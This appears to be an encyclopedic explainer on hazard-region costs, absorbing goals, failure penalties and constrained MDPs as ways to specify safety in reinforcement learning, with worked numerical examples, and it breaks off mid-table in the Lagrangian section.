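# Hazard-region costs and absorbing goal states as safety specifications in reinforcement learning

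## What a hazard region and an absorbing goal are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that lead to more total reward. The method suits problems where judging behaviour is easier than producing it. Its weakness is that the agent learns whatever raises the total, so the designer has to build anything they care about into the training, as a number or as a rule.

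Someone training a robot to cross a room will want to specify where it should end up and which areas it should avoid. Designers often specify the destination as an absorbing goal state, which ends the task and gives a single reward on arrival. For the areas to avoid, they commonly use a hazard region, a set of states they mark as unsafe, usually with a cost for being there. Both take a line or two of code, but small choices in those lines change what the agent learns, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how to combine the two.

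### States, actions, policy and return

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as a loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the field. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and enters a new state. A state describes the situation and must include everything about the past that affects the future. Position may be enough for a slow robot on a flat floor, but a car's state must also include its speed.

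The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts. Everything the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. Sutton and Barto include the reward calculation in the environment, even if it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. Any cost attached to a hazard belongs to the environment for the same reason.

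What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward that follows the first move, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives on move k is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts in full on the first move, as 0.9 on the second and as about 0.39 on the tenth. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count for more. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Since most environments involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state.

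Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game. A reward of +1 for reaching the goal and zero everywhere else follows this advice. It is less clear what the advice implies for a prohibition. On a walk to a gate, "keep off the flowerbed" is neither the goal nor a hint about how to reach it.

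### Why ending and staying for ever are the same

An absorbing state is one that the agent never leaves once it enters, and that yields no further reward or cost. Entering it is mathematically the same as ending the episode, and Sutton and Barto use this equivalence to treat tasks that end and tasks that never end with one set of equations.

Take an agent that reaches its goal on the fourth move and collects +1. If the episode stops there, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and the return is

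0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

If the agent instead stays at the goal forever with zero reward, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the infinite sum is again 0.729, because every term after the fourth is zero. The same reasoning holds for any discount factor and any rewards earned before arrival, so the two descriptions give every policy the same return, and the same policies are optimal under both.

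The return from one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. When an episode ends, there is no following step, so the return from there is zero by convention. The return from an absorbing state is also zero, because it is a sum of zero rewards.

The zero-reward condition is essential. If the agent stays on the goal and the software keeps giving it +1 per step, arriving on the fourth move is worth 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, and the problem changes because the agent is now rewarded for holding a position as well as reaching it. Zero reward also means that absorption removes any rewards or costs that would have followed, so it leaves an agent worse off if it had rewards ahead and better off if it had costs ahead.

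Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe a convention in which an agent that reaches the absorbing state stays there and executes a dummy action with zero reward. During learning, the experimenter then restarts the agent from a new starting state. The restart gives the agent more experience but doesn't change the return of the episode that just finished.

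Many goals in the research literature are not absorbing. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, a widely used simulated test in which a robot must reach a marked spot while avoiding hazards, the robot earns a reward each time it arrives, and the episode ends only when it runs past 1,000 steps. The task also gives a small reward on every step for getting closer. This is an example of shaping, which adds rewards for progress to make a sparse task easier to learn. Because the robot keeps going after it reaches a goal, results from this task need care when applied to an agent that reaches one goal and then stops.

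### Hazards, margins and costs

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the word "hazard" from systems safety, a field of engineering in which making a system safe means, in practice, keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. For a robot on a floor, those circumstances are often just regions of the floor.

- A hazard region is a set of states that the designer has marked as unsafe, often a disc of some radius around a point.
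- The safety margin of a state is its signed distance to the hazard's edge, positive outside and negative inside; for a disc it is the distance to the centre minus the radius.
- A hazard cost is a number charged at each step according to the agent's position relative to the hazard, and the designer keeps it apart from the reward.
- An indicator cost is a hazard cost of 1 inside the region and 0 outside.
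- A graded cost is a hazard cost that varies with depth inside the region or with nearness to it.

An agent can move freely in and out of a disc marked as a hazard region until the designer attaches a consequence, such as a cost, a lower reward or the end of the episode.

An agent can have a positive safety margin and still be unable to avoid the hazard. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second down a narrow lane with a fallen tree across it. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the tree, the driver can still avoid a crash. At 20 metres, the safety margin is 20 metres, but the car will hit the tree at roughly 9 metres per second even if the driver brakes immediately. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid the hazard forever, so it includes the car's state at 30 metres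 but not at 20.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give the formal version for systems without randomness. A state belongs to the kernel if at least one controller can keep the path from that state out of the failure set forever. Once a path leaves the kernel, failure follows within finite time whatever the controller does. They conclude that a rule like "do not step into the hazard now" is too weak, because the agent may obey it at every step until it reaches a state where every action breaks it. The cause is usually speed, as with the car, but it can also be a slope, a dead end or a low battery. For a slow robot that can halt on any move, the kernel is everything outside the hazard. An absorbing goal outside the hazard is always in the kernel, since an agent that never leaves the goal can never enter the hazard.

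### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot starts at a fixed point and must reach an absorbing goal, which gives a reward of +1 on arrival. No other state gives a reward. A disc-shaped hazard of radius 0.5 lies between the start and the goal. The robot can take a 4-move route that puts it inside the hazard after moves 2 and 3, both times 0.4 from the centre, or an 8-move detour that stays at least 1.0 from the centre. Every move succeeds, so the expected return equals the actual return. The discount factor is 0.9, and a reward on the first move is not discounted.

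| | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to the goal | 4 | 8 |
| Smallest distance to the hazard's centre after any move | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Smallest safety margin | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total indicator cost, undiscounted | 2 | 0 |
| Total graded cost, if each step costs its depth | 0.2 | 0 |
| Return | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 |

An agent that receives only the goal reward will cross the hazard, because the detour takes four extra moves and is therefore worth only 0.9⁴, or 0.656, times as much as the short route. With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route is worth 0.970 and the detour 0.932. The short route is worth more for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, the two routes are worth the same.

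When the robot cuts through the disc, it is following the best policy for the problem as posed, which did not include the hazard.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) trained agents on two layouts much like this one in *ROSARL*. In Pillar, a simulated task, a robot must go around one large hazard to reach a goal. In the other, a grid world, the agent earns +1 at the goal, loses 0.1 on every step and must stay out of a patch of lava. A random action replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time there, so an agent following a path beside the lava may still enter it, and a designer has to consider how likely that is. The two-route robot example leaves out this randomness.

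### Where the ideas come from

The absorbing goal is older than reinforcement learning as a field. It comes from the shortest path problem, in which each link between points has a length and the task is to reach a destination by the path of least total length. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied a version in which a decision at each point sets the probabilities of where the traveller goes next, and the aim is to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. The destination is absorbing, meaning that the traveller stays there after reaching it, and staying adds no cost. They trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time and called this a problem of pursuit. Eaton and Zadeh treated the positions of the pursuer and target together as a single state, which let them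 represent interception of a moving target as reaching a fixed destination.

Their analysis relies on the idea of a proper policy, one that reaches the destination with probability one from every starting point. They assume that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy incurs infinite cost from at least one start. The second assumption holds automatically when each step has a positive cost, since never reaching the destination then adds up to infinite cost. Under these conditions (and some technical ones on the available decisions), they prove that the best achievable costs are the only solution of the Bellman equation. In that equation, the value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and next-state value, and most learning algorithms work by adjusting value estimates to satisfy it.

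Without a discount, the two-route robot falls outside those conditions. It has no step costs and receives a reward only at the end, so it can wander forever without penalty. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis exclude a class of stopping problems with this structure and warn that their results fail there. Suppose every state except the goal is assigned a value of 5. From each of them the agent can move to another state with value 5 and collect no reward on the way, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation, although no policy can earn more than 1. A discount factor of 0.9 removes this false solution, because 5 is not 0.9 times 5. When a task gives reward only at the goal, the discount therefore rules out false solutions, as step costs do in the classical theory, but it also makes the robot hurry through the hazard.

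The separate cost comes from operations research. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within set limits. Safety researchers later adopted a form of this, the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises return while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget the designer chooses.

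Geibel and Wysotzki applied this idea to learning agents that can enter dangerous states. Their 2005 work calls these error states and builds on Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), which called them fatal. Their motivating example is a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when human lives are at stake. A robot's position inside an obstacle could also be an error state.

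Their construction applies absorption to hazards by making error states terminal. After an error state, the agent passes to one extra absorbing state at a cost of 1, and every other transition costs 0. An episode's undiscounted total cost is therefore 1 if it ends in an error and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is exactly the probability of error, which they call the risk. Although the risk is a property of whole trajectories, writing it as an expected sum lets an algorithm learn it in the same way as it learns the value. The designer then sets a threshold, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose risk stays below it. In their main test, the agent controlled the outflow of a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, and an error meant that the tank's level or concentrations had left their permitted ranges.

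The summed cost equals the probability of failure only if the cost has a discount factor of 1, though the rewards can have a smaller one. With discounting, a late failure counts for less than an early one, so the sum drops below the true probability. Massiani and colleagues use a discounted risk, which is not a probability but equals zero exactly when the path never fails. That is enough for a designer who wants no failures at all.

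The scheme of Geibel and Wysotzki gives a harsher result for the two-route robot than the indicator cost in the table. Entering the disc would end the episode, so the short route would stop after move 2. Its risk would be 1 and its return 0, because the robot would never reach the goal. Under the indicator cost, the episode continues after entry, and the same route has a return of 0.729.

### Three views and four disputes

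On one view, a single reward with a penalty for failure is enough. If the penalty for entering the hazard is large enough, going around it earns more total reward than going through it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend this view by appealing to what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising the expected sum of one signal can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Massiani and colleagues ask when such a penalty yields a policy that is both safe and best at the task.

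Ray and colleagues argue that safety needs its own cost and a budget. The short route then scores 0.729 with a cost of 2, the detour scores 0.478 with a cost of 0, and nobody has to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth. Oddly, they also invoke the reward hypothesis, arguing that if reward functions can express any goal, cost functions should be able to express a very wide range of constraints.

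A third view treats reaching the goal and avoiding the hazard region as two requirements that the agent may not trade away. This is naturally stated as a reach-avoid problem, in which the agent must enter a target set without first entering an unsafe set. The detour meets both requirements and the short route does not, however much quicker it is.

These views differ on four practical matters, all visible in the example. First, the robot's deepest position is only 0.1 inside the disc, yet an indicator cost treats it the same as the centre. Some designers would rather have the cost grow with depth, or begin before the edge. Second, the absorbing goal's single reward gives a novice agent nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal by chance, and after that the discount ranks the routes. Third, entering the hazard could end the episode, as it does for Geibel and Wysotzki, or the robot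 could incur the cost and continue. Fourth, someone had to choose the disc's radius of 0.5. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the critique that handwritten constraints merely move the problem of specifying what we want from the reward to the cost, and researchers disagree about whether people can write hazard regions down at all or whether the agent must learn them from data.

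## The view that one reward with a penalty for failure is enough

The simplest way to discourage the robot from cutting through the disc is to subtract a penalty from its reward each time a move ends there. The agent still maximises a single return, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train it, and the designer only has to choose one extra number, the size of the penalty.

### The penalty that sends the robot round

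Call the penalty p. On the short route the robot pays it after moves 2 and 3, when the discount shrinks it to 0.9p and 0.81p, so the return falls from 0.729 to 0.729 − 1.71p. The detour's return stays at 0.478, so the detour wins when

p > (0.7290 − 0.4783) / 1.71 = 0.2507 / 1.71 ≈ 0.147.

A penalty of about a seventh of the goal reward is enough to make the robot take the detour. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot gains less from the shorter route, and the threshold drops to 0.019. For these two routes, no discount factor raises the threshold above about 0.221, so a designer who set the penalty at 0.25 would get the detour without knowing the discount factor. A penalty of 1,000 would also produce the detour, with the same return of 0.478, because a robot that takes the detour never incurs the penalty.

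Calculating 0.147 required the lengths of both routes and the number of steps inside the disc. Designers rarely know these quantities in a real task, and many search a grid of penalty weights instead. The case for a single reward therefore depends on two general claims: that a large enough penalty always exists, and that exceeding it does no harm.

### Whether one number can express a prohibition

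If the reward hypothesis is right, a reward can express a prohibition just as it can any other purpose. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) traces the hypothesis to Richard Sutton in 2004 and treats it as a question about which preferences over outcomes a sum of rewards can reproduce.

A single reward can produce any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward that does this, with +1 for every action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Some reward therefore makes the robot take the detour, though this construction is little use to a designer who doesn't yet know the right policy. A single reward can express general preferences only if they satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the usual axioms of expected utility. Preferences that fail the additivity axiom may need a second signal that multiplies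 later rewards.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises a deeper objection. A single reward puts everything on one scale, so it cannot express goals that someone regards as incomparable or incommensurable. Geibel and Wysotzki had such goals in mind when they refused to weigh an explosion against a chemical plant's yield.

Defenders of this view have a good reply when a ban allows no exceptions. If every sufficiently large penalty leads to the same policies as the ban, then the penalty is only a device for finding the right policy, and nobody has to believe that its size measures how bad the harm is.

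### Why a finite penalty is enough without chance

Massiani and colleagues prove that one reward with a penalty for failure is enough in deterministic systems. They compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the agent maximises its return using only policies that avoid failure from every state in the viability kernel. In the penalised problem, it may use any policy but maximises the return minus the penalty p times the discounted risk, which is γ^t for a path that first fails at step t.

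The proof assumes that an agent outside the kernel must fail within some fixed number of steps, T. Such an agent loses at least pγ^T whatever it does, and it can collect only a limited amount of reward before failing. Raising p therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without bound. Inside the kernel, the best safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its value doesn't depend on p. At some finite p, leaving the kernel becomes worse than staying, so every optimal policy stays. Larger penalties don't change which policies are optimal for an agent that starts in the kernel, because they lower only the values of states that such an agent never visits when it acts optimally.

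In discrete time, any penalty above the following threshold is enough:

p* = [A(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (B − b)/γ − W] / γ^T

- A is the highest reward for one step outside the kernel.
- B is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and b the lowest reward for one that does.
- W is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

The division by γ^T usually matters most. With a discount factor of 0.9, this division multiplies the bracket by 2.9 when failure takes 10 steps and by 194 when it takes 50. A penalty that far away has little effect on an agent that discounts this heavily. For the same reason, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest state that makes failure certain, if the designer can identify it.

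They work through an example in continuous time. A robot on a shelf loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling, then receives a penalty p when it hits the floor. With a shelf 1 unit long, a robot speed of 0.2 units per unit of time, and rewards discounted by a factor of e per unit of time, their formula gives a minimum p of 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time, 13.7 for 2 units and 39.0 for 3.

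Making the robot more patient lowers the required penalty only up to a point. If rewards shrink by a factor of e every quarter-unit of time, the one-unit fall needs a penalty of 27. If they take ten units to shrink that much, it needs 5.4, slightly more than the original 4.4, because a more patient robot gives more weight to the unrewarding journey along the shelf.

The penalty is easiest to set when the agent is rewarded only at the goal. If failure ends the episode, an agent that can no longer avoid failure has no reward left to collect, so no term in the bracket is positive and any penalty above zero works. The two-route robot needed a penalty of 0.147 only because it could pass through the disc and still collect its reward. Massiani and colleagues note that their theorem extends to failures the agent survives, with a higher threshold to cover the reward it can collect afterwards.

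The size of the penalty becomes critical when designers add shaping. Massiani and colleagues show this with a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward only at the target position and speed, any positive penalty makes the optimal policy safe. A second reward, for being near the right height at any speed, needed a penalty of 111 because it also gave reward in states where a crash or escape was already certain. A third, which subtracted reward for moving fast, needed 136 because it made some safe states unattractive. The peak reward was about 1 or less in each case.

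### A bound the designer can compute

The quantity W in the formula is itself the solution of a hard problem. A cruder bound avoids it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, also assume deterministic dynamics and failure within H steps of a point of no return. They make unsafe states absorbing but, unlike the absorbing states described so far, theirs charge the agent C on every later step. The bound is

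C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. The derivation compares two extremes. An agent that takes an unsafe action might collect r_max for H steps and then pay C for ever. An agent that stays safe might collect only r_min for ever. The bound is the value of C at which even the luckiest unsafe agent does worse than the unluckiest safe one.

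With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is about 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on failure. The bound can be much larger than necessary. For the two-route robot, with H = 1, it is 0.111 per step, or 1.11 as a single penalty, but if entering the disc ends the episode, no penalty is needed because the short route gives no reward.

Thomas and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this bound. It learns a model of how the environment responds, simulates ten steps ahead, and updates C as it observes new rewards. They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, counting a fall as a violation or, for one robot, its head touching the ground. It matched or beat the returns of several safe-learning methods with a fraction of the violations. Some of that advantage may come from the model, which those methods lacked. The same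 algorithm without the penalty is a fairer comparison, and it learned about as efficiently but committed more violations.

### Letting the agent find its own penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues want to spare the designer even this calculation. Their setting has no discounting, and both goals and unsafe states are absorbing. They call a policy safe if, from every starting state, it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition still makes sense when no policy can bring that probability to zero.

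They illustrate the problem with a chain of four states. From the start, one action leads through an intermediate state to the goal, and the other leads straight to an unsafe state. Every move gives a reward of −1, so reaching the goal in two moves yields a return of −2, while failing in one move yields −1. The agent therefore chooses to fail, and it chooses the goal only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2.

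Their Minmax penalty is meant to give this threshold for any such problem:

R = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to an absorbing state, over all starting points and all policies that are sure to reach one. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. In the chain, R_min is −1, R_max is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, so the formula gives the correct value, −2.

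According to the accompanying theorem, every optimal policy is safe if the reward for failure is below R, whatever the task rewards are, and the optimal policy is unsafe if the reward for failure is above R.

As printed in the 2023 version, the theorem fails because of its definition of controllability, C. For each pair of distinct policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. If two distinct policies are equally safe from every state, C is zero and the formula divides by zero. Such pairs are common. A robot that can pass a hazard safely on either side has at least one, and so does the chain, because both actions do the same thing in the intermediate state and two policies that differ only there are equally safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid the problem when discussing the chain by counting only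 two "relevant" policies, but their definition doesn't include this restriction.

Leaving out pairs that are equally safe repairs the first half of the theorem, at least when the lowest task reward is at most zero and the highest is at least zero. The second half still fails, and the chain is a counterexample. Suppose each action at the start has the other's effect a quarter of the time, and the agent stays in the intermediate state on a quarter of its moves there. D is still 2, but C falls to 0.5, so the formula gives −4. Getting from the intermediate state to the goal now takes 1.33 moves on average, so going that way is worth −2.33. The safer action becomes optimal once the reward for failure is below −2.33. At −3 the optimal policy is therefore safe, although the theorem implies that it is unsafe. The repaired formula gives a sufficient penalty, but that penalty may be much larger than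 necessary.

Later versions move away from the exact formula. In a 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues use diameter and controllability only to give upper and lower bounds on the Minmax penalty, and they report that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. This removes the false second half. The poster doesn't redefine controllability, so the division by zero remains. The abstract of the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), mentions neither diameter nor controllability and presents the method as an algorithm.

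That algorithm has changed little since 2023. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference between them as its penalty whenever it enters an unsafe state. The reasoning is that D × R_min and D × R_max are roughly the lowest and highest possible values. The estimate treats C as 1, which ignores chance, but the penalty also grows as bad experiences lower the estimated values. This growth has no obvious limit. If every action in some state leads to failure on the next move, the value of that state approaches the current penalty, which becomes the new lowest value, and the penalty grows again.

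The experiments are encouraging in the setting the method was designed for. In the lava gridworld, Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent found for itself balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew as they made the agent's moves more random. Failures still rose with the randomness, since the agent starts next to the lava.

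They also modified a navigation task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, so that touching a hazard ended the episode. Over ten runs, their method had a far lower failure rate than an unconstrained learner and two budget-based methods with the budget set to zero. Its returns were lower, partly because the task also rewarded progress towards the goal, which favours direct routes. When hazards did not end the episode, a case their theory does not cover, the method still reduced violations during training, but combining safety with reward proved difficult.

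### When a large penalty slows learning

The claim that larger penalties do no harm is about optimal policies, but an agent in training has to find such a policy from a limited number of noisy episodes. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 in most episodes, but in one out of a hundred it has an accident and receives the penalty instead. With a penalty of 10, the standard deviation of its returns is about 1.1. With a penalty of 1,000, it is about 100, and the noise hides the differences between good and mediocre ways of doing the task.

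Several of the experiments above show the drawback of large penalties. When Thomas and colleagues fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower gains in reward. *CSPO* (2026) raises the same objection to a related method that penalises the amount by which expected total cost exceeds a budget. With a smooth penalty function, that method generally matches the constraint exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, and large weights can make training updates erratic and policies too cautious.

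Massiani and colleagues accept much of this. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice and point to methods that adjust it during training. They also concede that their proof does not carry over to neural networks. The proof relies on lowering the values of states from which failure is unavoidable without affecting safe ones, but a network computes both with the same weights, so a huge penalty outside the kernel can distort values inside it. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with neural networks is an open question.

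### When chance rules out perfect safety

When outcomes are random, a failure penalty can be too large even for a perfect learner. In *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) give an example with three routes across a grid, where they want the agent to take the middle one. Each move gives a reward of −1, and some squares may end the episode in failure. The failure probabilities below follow from their returns.

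| Route | Probability of failure | Return if failure pays 0 | Return if failure pays −10 | Return if failure pays −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.875 | −3 | −11.75 | −90.5 |
| Middle | 0.1 | −3.8 | −4.8 | −13.8 |
| Long | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

With no penalty, the agent takes the risky route because failing early saves it moves. With a penalty of 100, it takes the long route. Van Havermaet and colleagues conclude that a designer must already know the right policy to choose the right penalty. By their own numbers, though, the choice need not be so precise, since the middle route is best for any penalty between about 1 and 42. This range still has an upper limit, unlike the range in the deterministic theory. Someone who wanted no failures would be happy with the long route, so the disagreement is about whether some risk is acceptable.

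The problem is worse when every way of doing the task carries some risk. Suppose a gust blows the two-route robot into the disc on one detour in a hundred, which ends the episode. For a penalty of p, the detour is worth about 0.473 − 0.01p, ignoring the discount on the penalty. If p is above about 47, the robot does best by never leaving the start. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that policies that never finish have unboundedly bad returns.

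Perfect safety is sometimes possible even in random environments. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) defines a version of the viability kernel for these environments as the largest safe set in which some policy can keep the agent forever, whatever random events occur. If the agent starts in that set, a ban without exceptions still makes sense. *The Weakest Link* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training language models to reason. As the penalty grows without limit, the optimal policy satisfies the constraint with probability one, provided that at least one policy can satisfy it with a finite return. If none can, every policy's value goes to minus infinity, and no other method could meet the constraint either.

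A more basic limitation is that a plain penalty can fail to single out the policy the designer wants when the designer is willing to accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action that gives no reward and a gamble that gives reward but leads to failure. The risk limit allows it to gamble 10% of the time. The agent always gambles if the penalty is below 10 and never gambles if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is optimal, including always gambling.

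One response is to give the agent more information by adding the accumulated cost to the state, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues do, and to penalise only trajectories that break the limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes results of this kind, in which suitable penalties make optimal policies respect a limit on expected cost or on the probability of a violation. The agent maximises one reward, but the designer still has to define a separate cost and a limit, and has only moved them into the state.

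### Agents that act at random

Even in a deterministic world, the agent's own policy can introduce chance. Many current algorithms add a bonus, scaled by a temperature α, for entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show in *Viability of Future Actions* that the earlier equivalence no longer holds with this bonus. The optimal policy gives every action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value including the bonus. That probability is never zero, so no finite penalty makes the policy perfectly safe.

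A finite penalty can still make unsafe actions as unlikely as the designer wants. For an unsafe action to be a thousand times less likely than a safe one, its value must be 6.9α lower, where α is the temperature, so a higher temperature requires a larger penalty. Above some finite penalty, the most probable action in every state of the kernel is safe. A designer can therefore train a stochastic policy and deploy the version that always takes its most probable action.

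The entropy bonus also protected agents from disturbances they had not met in training. An agent near a hazard has fewer safe actions and so earns a smaller bonus, which encourages it to keep its distance. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum whose reward drew it towards a lean from which its motor could not recover. They trained it without noise, then added random torques of up to half the motor's maximum. The pendulum avoided failure in 16% of episodes with a temperature of 0.1 and in practically all of them with a temperature of 0.5.

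The evidence for this robustness is experimental, since the theorems cover only deterministic dynamics. A simulated one-legged hopper avoided failure in 31% of episodes at a temperature of 0.1 and in 92% at 0.8, under noise of up to half its control range. At high temperatures, however, some training runs produced a hopper that stayed safe by standing still.

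## The view that safety needs its own cost and a budget

With a penalty, the designer fixes how much reward the agent loses for entering the hazard, and the agent learns how often to enter it. With a budget, the designer instead decides how much hazard cost to accept, and the learning algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the agent within that limit.

### The constrained MDP

A constrained MDP is an ordinary MDP with one or more extra cost functions, each with its own budget. With a single hazard there is one cost and one budget, d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

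maximise J_R(π) over all policies π for which J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its total cost meets the condition, and feasible policies are ranked by reward. Researchers define the total cost as a discounted sum, a plain sum over an episode, or an average per step. The two-route robot's costs of 2 and 0 are plain sums.

Suppose the designer allows this robot 0.5 hazard steps per episode on average. Always taking the short route overspends the budget, and always taking the detour spends nothing. The robot can also choose at random. If it takes the short route with probability q, its expected cost is 2q, so the budget allows q to be as high as 0.25. The return is then

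0.25 × 0.729 + 0.75 × 0.478 = 0.541.

This is the best the robot can do within the budget, and it uses the whole budget. Each extra hazard step allowed would raise the return by half the difference between the two routes' returns, 0.2507/2 ≈ 0.125. This is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per hazard step at which the two routes are worth the same. It is a little below the 0.147 calculated earlier because that penalty was discounted and the cost here is not.

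Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) note in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, citing Altman, that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP may not. The result is odd as a safety policy, since the robot drives through the hazard on one trip in four simply because the budget allows it. With a budget of zero, the robot always takes the detour.

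### The case against a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. With a budget, the designer specifies that level directly.

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it can be to find penalty weights that work. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With only the marker requirement, all 7 runs met it and many also did well at the task. With the lava requirement added, 2 of 49 runs gave a good policy that met both. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs gave a good policy that met them all.

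A finer grid might have found a setting that worked, since seven values spread over a hundredfold range leave wide gaps. The requirements were also rates, not bans, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem that a large enough penalty enforces a ban. The result shows that the search becomes much harder as requirements are added, even when each is simple.

Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training. A penalty that eventually produces a careful robot may allow thousands of collisions along the way. The objection is weaker than it looks because a constrained MDP doesn't prescribe safe training either. It defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't specify how to explore without breaking the constraint. They propose tracking the cost rate, the total cost incurred in training divided by the number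 of steps. They also concede that agents trained with standard methods, without a model or a memory of past experience, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them.

They also argue that safety requirements saturate, meaning that beyond some point, reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A budget marks that point, whereas under a penalty the agent keeps giving up reward for ever smaller reductions in cost. This argument fits harms that people tolerate at a low level, such as wear on a motor. It fits less well when every entry into the hazard might injure someone, because the agent has no incentive to reduce harm that is within its budget.

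Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separate safety costs transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do. For example, a cost for striking a human still applies when the task changes from assembling one product to assembling another, while the reward for assembling the first product is of little use for the second.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The most common way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which combines the return and the cost in one expression:

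L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the multiplier, which is never negative. Training changes the policy to make L larger and changes λ to make L smaller. If the policy overspends, the bracket is positive and raising λ lowers L. If the policy underspends, lowering λ does. In practice this gives a loop:

1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average total cost.
2. Improve the policy with any standard algorithm, using the reward minus λ times the hazard cost in place of the reward.
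3. Add η × (average cost − d) to λ, where η is a small step size, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.
4. Go back to the first step.

Suppose the two-route robot runs the loop with a budget of 0.5, a step size of 0.05 and a starting multiplier of zero, and finds the best route for the current multiplier in every round. The detour is always worth 0.478.

| Round | Multiplier | Value of short route after penalty | Route taken | Cost minus budget |
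|---|---|---|---|---|
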